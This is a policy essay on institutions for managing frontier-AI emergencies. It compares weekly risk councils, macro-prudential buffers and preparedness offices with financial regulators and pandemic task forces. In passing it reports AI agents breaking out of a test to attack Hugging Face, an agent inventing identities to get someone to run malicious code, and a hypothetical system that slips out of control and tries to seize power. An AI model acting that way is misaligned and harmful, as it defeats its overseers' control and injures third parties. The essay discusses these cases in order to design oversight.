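In August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Oman Observer commentary *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) called for the federal government to convene an "AI risks council" every week. Its writer led CISA, the cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2025, which points to Jen Easterly. Easterly told a conference in 2023, while she was in that job, that "we really don't have a lot of time" to regulate AI, according to IT Brew's *CISA chief Jen Easterly warns AI is outpacing US's ability to regulate* (2023).

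Technical leaders from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would sit on the council with senior intelligence and security officials. Each week they would review incidents, near-misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and of Chinese developers. They would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals and ask what the government should do if it were true. The result would be a classified assessment setting out the scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take.

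Under the commentary's proposal, the council would send its assessment to one senior White House official, who would decide how to respond and be accountable for what happened next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or bring the gravest risks to the president's attention. CISA's earlier partnership with technology companies, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, showed that competitors would share information about threats, but in the author's view it lacked a regular schedule and consequences.

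In its first week, the council could have discussed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the case of an Anthropic agent that invented identities to persuade a person to run malicious code. Officials who saw both cases together could have asked every other developer to check its own tests. But the council would have heard about the Medicare breach only if OpenAI chose to report it, and it would not have heard about the false police tip, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

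The plan needs no new law, so it would be quick to start and easy for the next president to stop. It would also give companies a seat on the body that judges how dangerous their models are. Excluding them would deprive the body of the people who know the most about those models, but including them could let them weaken an assessment that threatened a product launch.

A bigger problem is that the council's weekly question would lead to about fifty alarming stories a year for the White House official, because a handful of odd incidents nearly always has a plausible and frightening explanation. Listing the evidence against each story would help, as would recording which stories turned out to be right, although only people with security clearance could check that record.

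### Safety buffers for AI companies

Pranav Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, borrowed a more technical approach from banking. After 2008, regulators adopted the international Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital when their assets are riskier or when lending across the economy is growing unusually fast. Rules aimed at the whole financial system are called "macro-prudential". Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed an equivalent for models that AI companies use internally, before or instead of releasing them.

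The design has two layers. Layer A sends warnings to people who can act on them, and adapts the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 plan for an office in the Commerce Department. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and failures of safety training. A coordinator would sort the reports by severity and pass each to one of four working groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan agreed in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network. Extreme cases would go to the National Security Council.

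Layer B sets how strict a company's safeguards must be, using three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. For example, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.25, would score 2 × 10²⁶. If the company connected the model to many more of its systems and the model's reach rose to 0.75, the score would triple and the company would have to tighten its controls.

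Cumulative Red-Team Hours count the time experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour by a fully independent tester counts as 1 with full access to the model and 0.2 through its public interface. The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model follows its safety rules under pressure. A model with a high ECAR, few testing hours or a low robustness score would need larger buffers, meaning more testing, more audits, slower deployment or less access to tools and networks.

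Recent readings of these measures would set the normal level of the buffers. If a model crossed a danger threshold fixed in advance, its controls would tighten immediately. A third trigger, a rise in the "Capability Surge Index," would apply to the whole industry. For this index, the coordinator would track how fast ECAR was rising across the largest developers, along with dangerous test results and scores on standard tasks. If the index rose, the coordinator could choose whether to tighten everyone's requirements, but would have to explain its decision publicly. In the sorting stage, the coordinator would also look for failures shared between companies, such as the same jailbreak working on models from two developers.

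This plan belongs with the councils because, like financial stability councils, it would look for dangers that build up across an industry, though no panel of agency heads would vote. In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Mehta calls by its older name, CAISI, would evaluate them. Mehta acknowledges that neither agency has a mandate to compel reports or enforce requirements, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

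The Hugging Face attack shows the main weakness of ECAR. A model in a sealed test has almost no reach, so it would score close to zero. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum reach for powerful models and recalculating the score when reach changes. But OpenAI's agents extended their own reach by breaking out of the test, and OpenAI recognised them only afterwards, so the score would have been corrected after the harm.

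Mehta also concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that reprices a developer's risk every day, and no central bank that can step in after a failure. He acknowledges the objection that his ratios could therefore look rigorous without being so, and says they should be tested in exercises before anyone relies on them. The requirement to explain decisions publicly by reference to a common number could be useful sooner, because it would work even if the number were rough.

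### An international board

In August 2023, Ian Bremmer, president of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran Inflection AI, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox*. It was one of three international bodies they proposed. The others were a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate change and an arms-control arrangement led by the United States and China.

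The board would react when AI caused dangerous disruption. Bremmer and Suleyman modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from around the world. With support from national authorities, it would pool their expertise, look for weaknesses and coordinate crisis responses. It would also deal directly with large technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with banks whose failure would endanger others.

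If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous open model, the board "must have the clear authority" to take it down or direct national authorities to do so, a power that goes far beyond the financial precedent. The summary in Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) leaves this power out and describes a body that assesses and coordinates. Governments can join a coordinating body without giving up much, but a takedown power would probably require a treaty and new laws in each country.

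Taking down an open model may also be impossible by the time a board meets. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its debut in 2023. Removing the original file would not remove the copies. The power would be more useful if the board could act before release, but the board would then be licensing models rather than responding to crises.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

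Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the 2010 financial reform law. The treasury secretary chairs it. The other voting members are the heads of eight federal financial agencies and an independent expert on insurance, and five more officials attend without a vote. The council must identify and respond to threats to the financial system.

The council can designate a company that is not a bank as important to the whole financial system, which places the company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, or seven when all ten seats are filled. The treasury secretary, who chairs the council, must be among them and can therefore block a designation alone. The council can also recommend that a regulator adopt stricter standards for an activity. The regulator then has 90 days to adopt them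 or explain in writing why it won't, which is a form of comply or explain.

The council designated four companies under the first power: AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. The independent insurance expert, Roy Woodall, voted against designating the two life insurers, Prudential and MetLife.

MetLife sued over its designation and won. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, ruled that the council had broken its own guidance by failing to assess how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and that it should have considered the cost of designation to the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018. Meanwhile GE Capital sold more than half of its assets, and the council lifted its designation in June 2016. The council lifted AIG's designation in September 2017 and Prudential's in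 October 2018, which left no company designated.

This record is partly a success, though it looks like a failure. GE Capital had strong reasons of its own to shrink, but designation gave it another, and shrinking made it less dangerous. Prudential, by contrast, shed its designation after a change of administration without becoming much smaller. The rules have also changed with politics. Mehta notes that the council tightened its framework in 2023 and in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change.

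An AI council with a similar power would face similar lawsuits. A developer named as systemically important could argue that the council had not estimated how likely its models were to cause a disaster. An AI council would have very few past failures on which to base such an estimate, whereas bank regulators had decades of them.

The council came closest to using its second power with money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts. After a run on these funds in 2008, the SEC considered new rules, but its chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped the effort in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners opposed it. Timothy Geithner, the treasury secretary, took the matter to the council, which published draft recommendations that November. The SEC proposed rules the next year and adopted them in July 2014, so the council never issued a final recommendation.

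Pressure from the council probably helped move a divided SEC to act, but it did not ensure good rules. In March 2020 investors fled from the same kind of fund, and the Federal Reserve had to lend again. The SEC later concluded that a provision in its 2014 reform letting funds restrict withdrawals had encouraged investors to leave early.

The council's current work on AI is mostly about helping banks use it. According to the US Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and the council's chair, announced a programme of roundtables in December 2025 to find the "highest-value AI use cases" and to cover cybersecurity and financial stability. The programme fits Bessent's priorities, and the chair's priorities largely determine what the council does.

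### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Union set up its own council, the European Systemic Risk Board, after the same crisis. It began work in January 2011 and covers the whole financial system. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and national central bank governors hold most of the votes. The Board can issue warnings about dangers and recommendations on how to address them. Only the recipient of a recommendation must respond, by reporting what it has done or justifying doing nothing, a rule the Europeans call "act or explain". The Board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation, or to make a warning or recommendation public.

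In November 2016 the Board published warnings to eight countries, including Austria, about rising house prices and household debt. Two years later an Austrian committee published guidelines on prudent mortgage lending, but banks did not have to follow them. Lending standards remained loose, and in February 2022 the Board published a recommendation calling on Austria to set binding limits. Austria's limits took effect on 1 August 2022. In general, borrowers had to put down at least 10% and spend no more than 40% of their income on debt payments.

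Austria took almost six years to act after the warning and about six months after the recommendation. The duty to answer a recommendation may explain part of the difference, since the Board, the country and the danger were the same. But house prices had risen a lot in between, which made the case easier to accept, and Austrian officials had already discussed binding rules. Germany, which also received a recommendation in 2022, raised banks' capital requirements but, as of 2025, had not created the legal limits on borrowers' debt relative to income that the Board wanted.

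Even a successful result can come too late. Austria's mortgage limits took effect in the same summer that interest rates rose sharply, so lending would have fallen anyway. The limits expired in June 2025.

### The Financial Stability Board and frontier AI

The Financial Stability Board, which Bremmer and Suleyman took as their model, has less formal power than either the American or the European council. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, played a very low-key role between 1999 and 2007, according to New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013). G20 governments replaced it with the stronger FSB in 2009. But the FSB's decisions are not binding under its articles of association (FSB, 2013), and members can withdraw from any that conflict with their own laws or policies.

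Since 2009 the Board has also run an early-warning exercise with the International Monetary Fund, in which officials privately brief finance ministers twice a year on unlikely but severe dangers. The privacy encourages frankness, but outsiders cannot tell which warnings ministers heard or what they did about them. A classified weekly assessment of AI risks would have the same drawback.

After a meeting in June, the FSB (2026) reported that powerful new models had worried regulators, and that rushed attempts to fix software flaws could add to the problem. On 31 August, the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, sent the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across markets. He called on governments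 to support the safe release of models. According to Seers, reporting for Reuters, he said many countries had no system for managing this.

A council can see risks that many firms share, whereas an AI developer worries about its own model and a bank about its own computers. Bailey's letter is a good example. It was about banks in many countries relying on the same few technology suppliers, so that one attack could hit all of them. He told financial firms to prepare for several failures at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

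However, the letter went to finance ministers, most of whom do not regulate AI companies. The FSB (2026) added only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". In October it published 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes as a toolkit that firms can adapt. The practices do not cover how developers test or release their models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also reported that in November the FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027 and said it would finish its work programme early that year.

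The European Central Bank moved faster. It told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October 2026 for dealing with threats from new AI models, PYMNTS reported. It could require a reply because it has authority over banks, but it could not order an AI developer to do anything either.

### The White House Coronavirus Task Force

The White House announced its Coronavirus Task Force, a council created without a statute, on 29 January 2020, one day before WHO declared an international emergency. Alex Azar, the health secretary, was its first chair, and the eleven other members came from the health, state, transport and homeland security departments and the White House.

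The task force was well timed, but the head of the FDA joined only about a month later. The government's own coronavirus tests were faulty in early February, and other laboratories needed FDA permission to use tests they had developed. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February. Azar could have brought the FDA together with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which made the faulty tests, without any task force, because both agencies belonged to his department. Still, the task force was badly designed, because it dealt with testing but at first left out the official who controlled it.

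From late June the Task Force sent each state governor a weekly report on infections with detailed recommendations, but it did not publish the reports. The public saw one only in July, when the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, obtained a report dated 14 July that put 18 states in a "red zone" for new cases. The report recommended that Georgia require masks across the state. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, had just issued an order that stopped cities from requiring them. Kemp might have rejected the advice even if it had been public, but because it was not, he did not have to give his reasons and voters could not compare his decision with it.

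The Task Force also depended on the president's support. On 5 May 2020 Vice-President Mike Pence, who had replaced Azar as chair, said the White House was considering winding it down. The next day Donald Trump said it would continue indefinitely. It ended with his presidency in January 2021, while the pandemic was still killing thousands of Americans a day.

### What a council sees that one agency misses

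AIG before 2008 is the best evidence for the claim that councils see more than individual regulators. The insurer sold protection on about $79 billion of securities tied largely to mortgages, and did not set aside enough money to pay if they fell in value. Because AIG owned a savings bank, its overall supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, while other regulators supervised the banks that had bought the protection. None of them combined the information from both sides, which a council with data from every regulator could have done. In September 2008 the government had to lend AIG $85 billion to prevent a collapse.

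Ronald Reagan had already created a council of regulators, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in 1988. Its members were the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the futures commission, published questions about whether the market in privately traded derivatives, which included AIG's contracts, needed more oversight. The heads of the other three agencies publicly opposed her the same day, and Congress soon barred her commission from acting for several months. In November 1999, after Born had left, the working group recommended that Congress exempt most of these contracts from the commission's control. Congress did so in December 2000.

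In this case a single agency saw the danger, and the council helped to dismiss it. Born had asked questions but had not predicted AIG's collapse, so nobody can say more oversight would have prevented it. Still, when most members of a council share a mistake, the council can make it harder to correct, because a lone dissenter faces the combined authority of the others.

The bank failures between March and May 2023 show a milder version of the problem. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, which customers withdraw quickly when they are worried. These made up 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve supervised that bank, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised the other two. The Financial Stability Oversight Council was supposed to find weaknesses like this one, spread across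 banks with different supervisors.

The council's members had the information but did not decide to act on it. The Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank on file. On 6 March, four days before that bank failed, Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chair and a council member, said publicly that American banks had $620 billion in unrealised losses on their securities. The council's December 2022 annual report discussed rising interest rates but made no formal recommendation about them to any regulator.

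Councils seem most useful when members each hold part of the same information and share it in a common format. The European Board could compare house prices and debt across many countries, and it warned several governments that might each have thought their own market normal. An AI council would find such comparisons harder. PYMNTS noted that by the end of August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly hacked outside organisations. Until those cases became public, the facts were inside the companies, and a council of government agencies would have had nothing to compare.

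### Shared responsibility

Critics object that when ten agencies share a responsibility, no single agency is accountable for it. Each head can assume that another will act, and can later say that the council discussed the matter. Officials also avoid criticising colleagues whose votes they will need.

In 2010 Congress tried to keep responsibility from being spread across the members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Every year, each voting member must sign a statement to Congress saying either that government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the financial system stable, or what else they should do. This should make each member personally accountable, but in practice the members have usually signed one joint statement in general terms, which spreads the responsibility again.

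The objection is less damaging to a council that only advises, provided someone else has a duty to act. Austria's government had to answer the European Board's recommendation. The August commentary on AI follows the same logic by giving decisions to a single official. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, as chair of the Super Intelligence Force, about AI-enabled attacks. A named chair at least gives Congress a specific person to contact, although Clayton has no legal duty to reply.

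### Features of the better councils

| Council | Can the chair bring matters to a vote? | Must anyone answer its advice? | Analysts of its own | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Working Group, 1988 | No formal votes | No | No | Backed the exemption for derivatives |
| Coronavirus Task Force | No formal votes | No | Few, mostly borrowed | Early meetings, advice kept from the public |
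| Financial Stability Board | Works by consensus | No | A small secretariat | Public warning on AI in 2026 |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Yes, and can veto a designation | Yes, if the recommendation is final | Yes, in the Office of Financial Research | Helped to move the SEC on money market funds |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Yes | Yes, for recommendations | A secretariat and scientific advisers | Austria's binding mortgage limits |

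The evidence is strongest for published recommendations that someone must answer, but five councils are too few to prove which features matter, and the two with the clearest results were also backed by laws. The European Board's recommendation to Austria led to binding limits far sooner than its warning had. The American council's draft on money market funds seems to have worked partly because the SEC knew a final version would force it to reply publicly. The Task Force's private reports to governors had no such effect.

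Giving the chair control over votes helps when the chair wants action, as Geithner did in 2012, but it also lets an unwilling chair keep a subject off the agenda. An AI council could avoid this if any three members could demand a vote and the council had to publish the result, including dissents. Under those rules, Born would still have lost, but Congress would have had her reasons alongside the majority's.

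The evidence for having analysts is weaker. The American council had analysts in 2022 and still made no recommendation about the banks that failed. A secretariat can collect data that members would otherwise not share, but it cannot make them act on the results. An AI council probably needs analysts more than a financial one does, because few of the agencies that would sit on it employ people who can read an agent's logs.

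None of the three AI proposals has all of these features. The weekly council would have a named official to act on its advice, but its assessments would be classified. Mehta's coordinator would have to explain its decisions on industry-wide buffers in public, but could not compel anyone to comply. Bremmer and Suleyman's board would have the strongest power, but no government has agreed to cede that power. The simplest improvement would be to publish a short unclassified version of each weekly recommendation, name the agency it was addressed to, and require that agency to reply by a fixed date. The council could start publishing without a new law, but Congress would have to write the deadline into a statute to bind independent agencies and later presidents.

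## A preparedness office created by law

A council that meets every week will mostly discuss that week's incidents. A preparedness office's main job is the slower work that has to be done beforehand, such as settling who may order a model taken offline, finding out which hospitals would lose a service if the model stopped, and checking that each developer's emergency number reaches a person at night. The office writes plans, runs drills and keeps tools ready, including draft orders, contact lists and contracts for outside experts. If Congress creates the office by statute, only Congress can abolish it.

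A regulator writes rules and punishes companies that break them. A preparedness office mainly plans what other officials will do, and needs little power over companies beyond the ability to get information from them. A task force usually forms after trouble has started, with staff on loan from other agencies. The president created the Super Intelligence Force and could close it at any time.

A preparedness office also has a political weakness that the others lack. In a good year nothing happens, so the office has nothing to show for its budget and is an easy target for cuts.

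### Three emergencies on paper

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made a detailed case for an AI office of this kind. They described three emergency scenarios and asked how the US government would learn of each one and what it could then do.

In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its own research, and progress speeds up about tenfold. The safety staff ask for a pause, but executives refuse because a less careful rival might build the same thing. Within days or months, nobody at the company understands the experiments well enough to control the system, which eventually tries to seize power. In the second, a company stops work on a similar model because its safeguards are not ready, and a foreign government steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that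 has passed its safety tests. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model can then help people make biological weapons.

Wasil and colleagues claim only that these scenarios are plausible. The first depends on two disputed assumptions, that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. The third requires only a model with dangerous knowledge and a safeguard that fails, so even sceptics about runaway AI have reason to plan for it.

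They found gaps at three points:

- **Detection.** Joe Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump later revoked, required developers to report the results of their safety tests. A developer that noticed a dangerous ability in some other way did not have to report it.
- **Escalation.** A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not see why faster AI research was a security matter.
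- **Response.** Officials had not worked out in advance what they would do. If a model's weights had already leaked, they would have few options left.

To improve detection, Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. They also recommended placing government auditors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator does with inspectors at power plants, and setting up a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. For response, they recommended written plans with triggers, agreements about which agency does what, and regular drills. A new AI emergency preparedness office would handle many of these tasks, forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president.

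The interviews might have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government what it had found, and a monthly interview would very probably have taken place in that time. But the interviewer would have had to ask the right question of someone who knew, and American officials would then have had to tell Australia.

The proposed office would have little power to act on what it learned. In the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. They acknowledge that officials may need legal authority and information, such as the location of the main data centres, before the emergency begins. The office could prepare the order to halt development, but another body would need the power to issue it.

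Wasil and colleagues also say that the government can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This is true of plans, drills and hotlines, but some other measures they discuss would affect innovation, including limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models and, in extreme cases, moving development into a government project.

### Playbooks and drills

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, makes a similar complaint about the reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union: "reporting is not response". California's Office of Emergency Services, for instance, must review incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to plan for an AI emergency. The Future Society works with federal and state officials to test how existing AI laws would cope with a national security crisis. It also points out that no American agency can verify where the most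 powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Without that information, a plan to shut down a rogue model would be hard to carry out.

The Future Society wants the federal government to write playbooks for AI failures. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian emergency worker welcomed the idea of adapting tools from existing crisis plans to AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that crises seldom produce new mechanisms of government and more often bring existing ones into use. If so, officials in an AI crisis will use whatever plan is at hand, even one written for something else, which is a reason to start early.

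Drills can show where such a plan would fail. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for cyberattacks. Participants struggled to say when frequent attacks became a national crisis. They also found it awkward to act against a company the state had promoted. In the second round, a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had over the first developer.

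RAND, an American think tank, has also run exercises on advanced AI that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members. But a think tank cannot make an agency fix the faults that an exercise exposes. A law could require a preparedness office to publish each fault, name the agency responsible and repeat the exercise a year later.

### China's four phases

China has gone further than the United States in including AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI.

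Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, and the country's information security standards committee, TC260, applied them to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The table gives examples that Zhang and colleagues suggest for each phase. Several of these examples are not yet practice in China.

| Phase | Aim | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely and write the response in advance | Companies fix dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires |
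| Monitoring and early warning | Find an emergency early | Regular capability tests; cloud companies watch for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Suspend or restrict a model; report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Reviews that do not assign blame; drills based on past incidents |

The TC260 guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. TC260 asks companies to prepare, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own performance afterwards. Grundy and Sadler conclude in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

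That description is generous, because the national plan only includes AI in a list, and the guidelines are recommendations to companies that offer AI services to the public. Zhang and colleagues say that China's current AI rules mainly target harmful content and security failures, not catastrophes. They propose that regulators refuse to register a public model unless its developer has a safety policy with capability thresholds and the model has passed tests for catastrophic risk. Voluntary promises have produced little so far. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks. None has done so, though several companies from other countries have also broken the promise.

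China's regulators did respond quickly to a smaller problem in early 2026, after the open-source AI agent OpenClaw had spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told users to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that misbehaved. The episode tested the warning phase more than the other phases, because the product's faults were public. Officials would find it much harder to see an agent in a company's private test.

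China also has no single office for AI emergencies, so even with a good plan, its ministries could argue over who should carry it out. Grundy and Sadler warn that Australia might by default handle an AI crisis under arrangements designed for cyberattacks, and so involve the wrong people. Something like this happened in the Medicare case, when staff treated OpenAI's email as a report of a software flaw.

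### No bill for such an office

None of the main AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would create an AI preparedness office. Wasil and colleagues did not say that their proposed office needed a statute, though they modeled it on a White House pandemic office that Congress had created by law.

The bills closest to this proposal would create a regulator (the FRONTIER Act) or a testing centre (H.R. 9363). The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials a useful emergency tool but no dedicated staff to plan when and how to use it. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argued in April that no proposed legislation dealt with the moment when a crisis hits. The summer's bills partly fill that gap by providing for emergency orders.

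Other plans would give preparedness work to existing bodies. CNAS would have agencies update their own playbooks and hold regular exercises, and the Federation of American Scientists would have an enlarged testing centre coordinate the response to a crisis. Either would be quicker to set up than a new office. But agencies with daily duties may postpone the planning, because missed drills draw no complaints until there is an emergency.

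The government's improvisation in June 2026 shows the harm in postponing such an office. John Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) recounts how the administration ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Officials would have learned from one telephone call during a drill that the company could not carry out the order as written. Bailey concluded that the country had no institution built to measure the risks of frontier AI or act on them. The Super Intelligence Force has since taken on some of this work, and its 120-day review could recommend a permanent office.

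### Two White House pandemic offices

The United States has had pandemic preparedness offices both with and without a statute. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Barack Obama's administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence within the National Security Council staff. In 2016 the council's staff produced a 69-page playbook that listed the questions officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak and the agencies that should answer them. Early steps included checking stocks of protective equipment.

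In May 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, merged the directorate into a larger one that also handled weapons of mass destruction. Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had headed the original directorate, left the council. No law had created the directorate, so Bolton did not need permission to merge it.

People who ran the work still disagree about the merger's effects. Beth Cameron, who had led the original directorate, argued in March 2020 that its closure had slowed the government's response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged one, replied that combining the teams had made them stronger because work on natural outbreaks and on biological weapons required the same expertise. Officials told Politico that the 2016 playbook was out of date and that newer plans had replaced it. But in the health department's 2019 exercise, those newer plans left agencies unsure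 who was in charge. A separate White House team might have pressed them to settle the question, but it would have had only a few months to do so before the virus appeared.

Joe Biden restored the directorate on 20 January 2021, the day he took office. In December 2022, Congress tried to make the function permanent with a bipartisan law that created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. The office had to advise the president, coordinate federal agencies, and send Congress a review of preparedness every two years and a longer-term outlook every five years. It opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor. In 2024, it coordinated the federal response to bird flu in dairy cattle.

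Friedrichs left when the administration changed in January 2025. Trump did not replace him, and the office soon had no staff. Gerald Parker, the senior White House official for biosecurity, resigned in July. That year, the United States had its most measles cases in more than three decades.

The statute protected the office's name, its legal duties and its place in the White House. The office still exists, and a future president could appoint a director without asking Congress for a new law. That benefit is limited, because Biden had restored the earlier directorate on his first day without a law. The statute did not require the president to fill the post, keep a minimum number of staff or spend a fixed sum. Congress is still entitled to the office's reports, and members can hold hearings when they don't arrive. A court might also order the office to produce a report, since judges will compel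 a specific act such as delivering a report by a due date, but whoever sued would first have to show that the missing report had injured them.

### The Office of Financial Research

Congress protected its financial early-warning office more carefully. The 2010 financial reform law created the Office of Financial Research within the Treasury to collect data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council and look for dangers that individual regulators might miss. Its work is closer to detecting threats than to running drills, but it is the best test of whether independent funding and legal powers can protect an office whose success is hard to see.

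The director of the Office of Financial Research serves a six-year term and must testify to Congress every year, and no other official can require advance review of that testimony. Large banks pay for the office through fees, so it does not depend on annual appropriations. It can also require financial companies to supply data, by subpoena if necessary. An AI equivalent would charge fees to developers or cloud companies and have the right to see AI agents' logs.

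The protections shielded the office from Congress better than from the Treasury. In June 2017 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the office, but the Senate never passed it. The director, Richard Berner, resigned at the end of that year, before his term was over. By law, the director sets the budget in consultation with the treasury secretary. In 2018, under an acting director, the administration cut the budget by about a quarter and eliminated roughly a third of the posts. The cuts did not save taxpayers money, because banks funded the office.

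| Office | Legal basis | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health security directorate | President's decision | White House budget | Merged in 2018, restored in 2021 |
| Pandemic preparedness office | Statute of 2022 | Depends on yearly decisions | Without staff in 2025 |
| Office of Financial Research | Statute of 2010 | Fees on large banks | Survived an abolition bill in 2017, shrank in 2018 |

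Even before the cuts, the office was slow to use its strongest power, which is to demand data from companies. Banks and funds lend to one another overnight through repurchase agreements, or repos, and a run on this market helped to bring down Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008. Congress gave the office the power in 2010, but it did not adopt a rule for collecting repo data regularly until February 2019. It extended the collection to a large, poorly understood part of the market in 2024. Caution explains some of the delay, since supplying data is expensive for companies and other regulators already held some of it. But an AI office that took as long to require regular data would be of little use, so a statute should name the first data set and the date by which developers must supply it.

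The comparison suggests that a law creating an AI office should also include provisions to keep it working. Fees would protect its income. A named career deputy would keep it running whenever the director's post was empty, and a minimum staff would make it harder to cut the office until it couldn't do its work. If the law also required a yearly drill with a published result, outsiders would be able to notice if the drills stopped. A determined president could still appoint a director who did as little as the law allowed.

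### Living wills for banks

The 2010 law also makes large banks prepare for their own failure. Each must file a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without endangering the rest of the financial system. The plan covers which parts the bank would sell or close, how its parts would get cash in the meantime, and which shared services, such as payments or computer systems, would have to keep running.

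The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans. If both find that a plan is not credible, the bank must correct it. If it doesn't, the agencies can raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of the business.

Banks filed the first plans in 2012. In April 2016 the two agencies rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. They gave the banks until October to fix specific faults, and four did. In December the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying nonbank companies until it fixed its remaining faults, and it passed the following April. After nearly four years of softer criticism, the threat of a penalty produced corrections within a year. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley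 were treated more leniently because a rejection required both agencies to agree, and only one agency judged Goldman's plan not credible while only the other judged Morgan Stanley's not credible.

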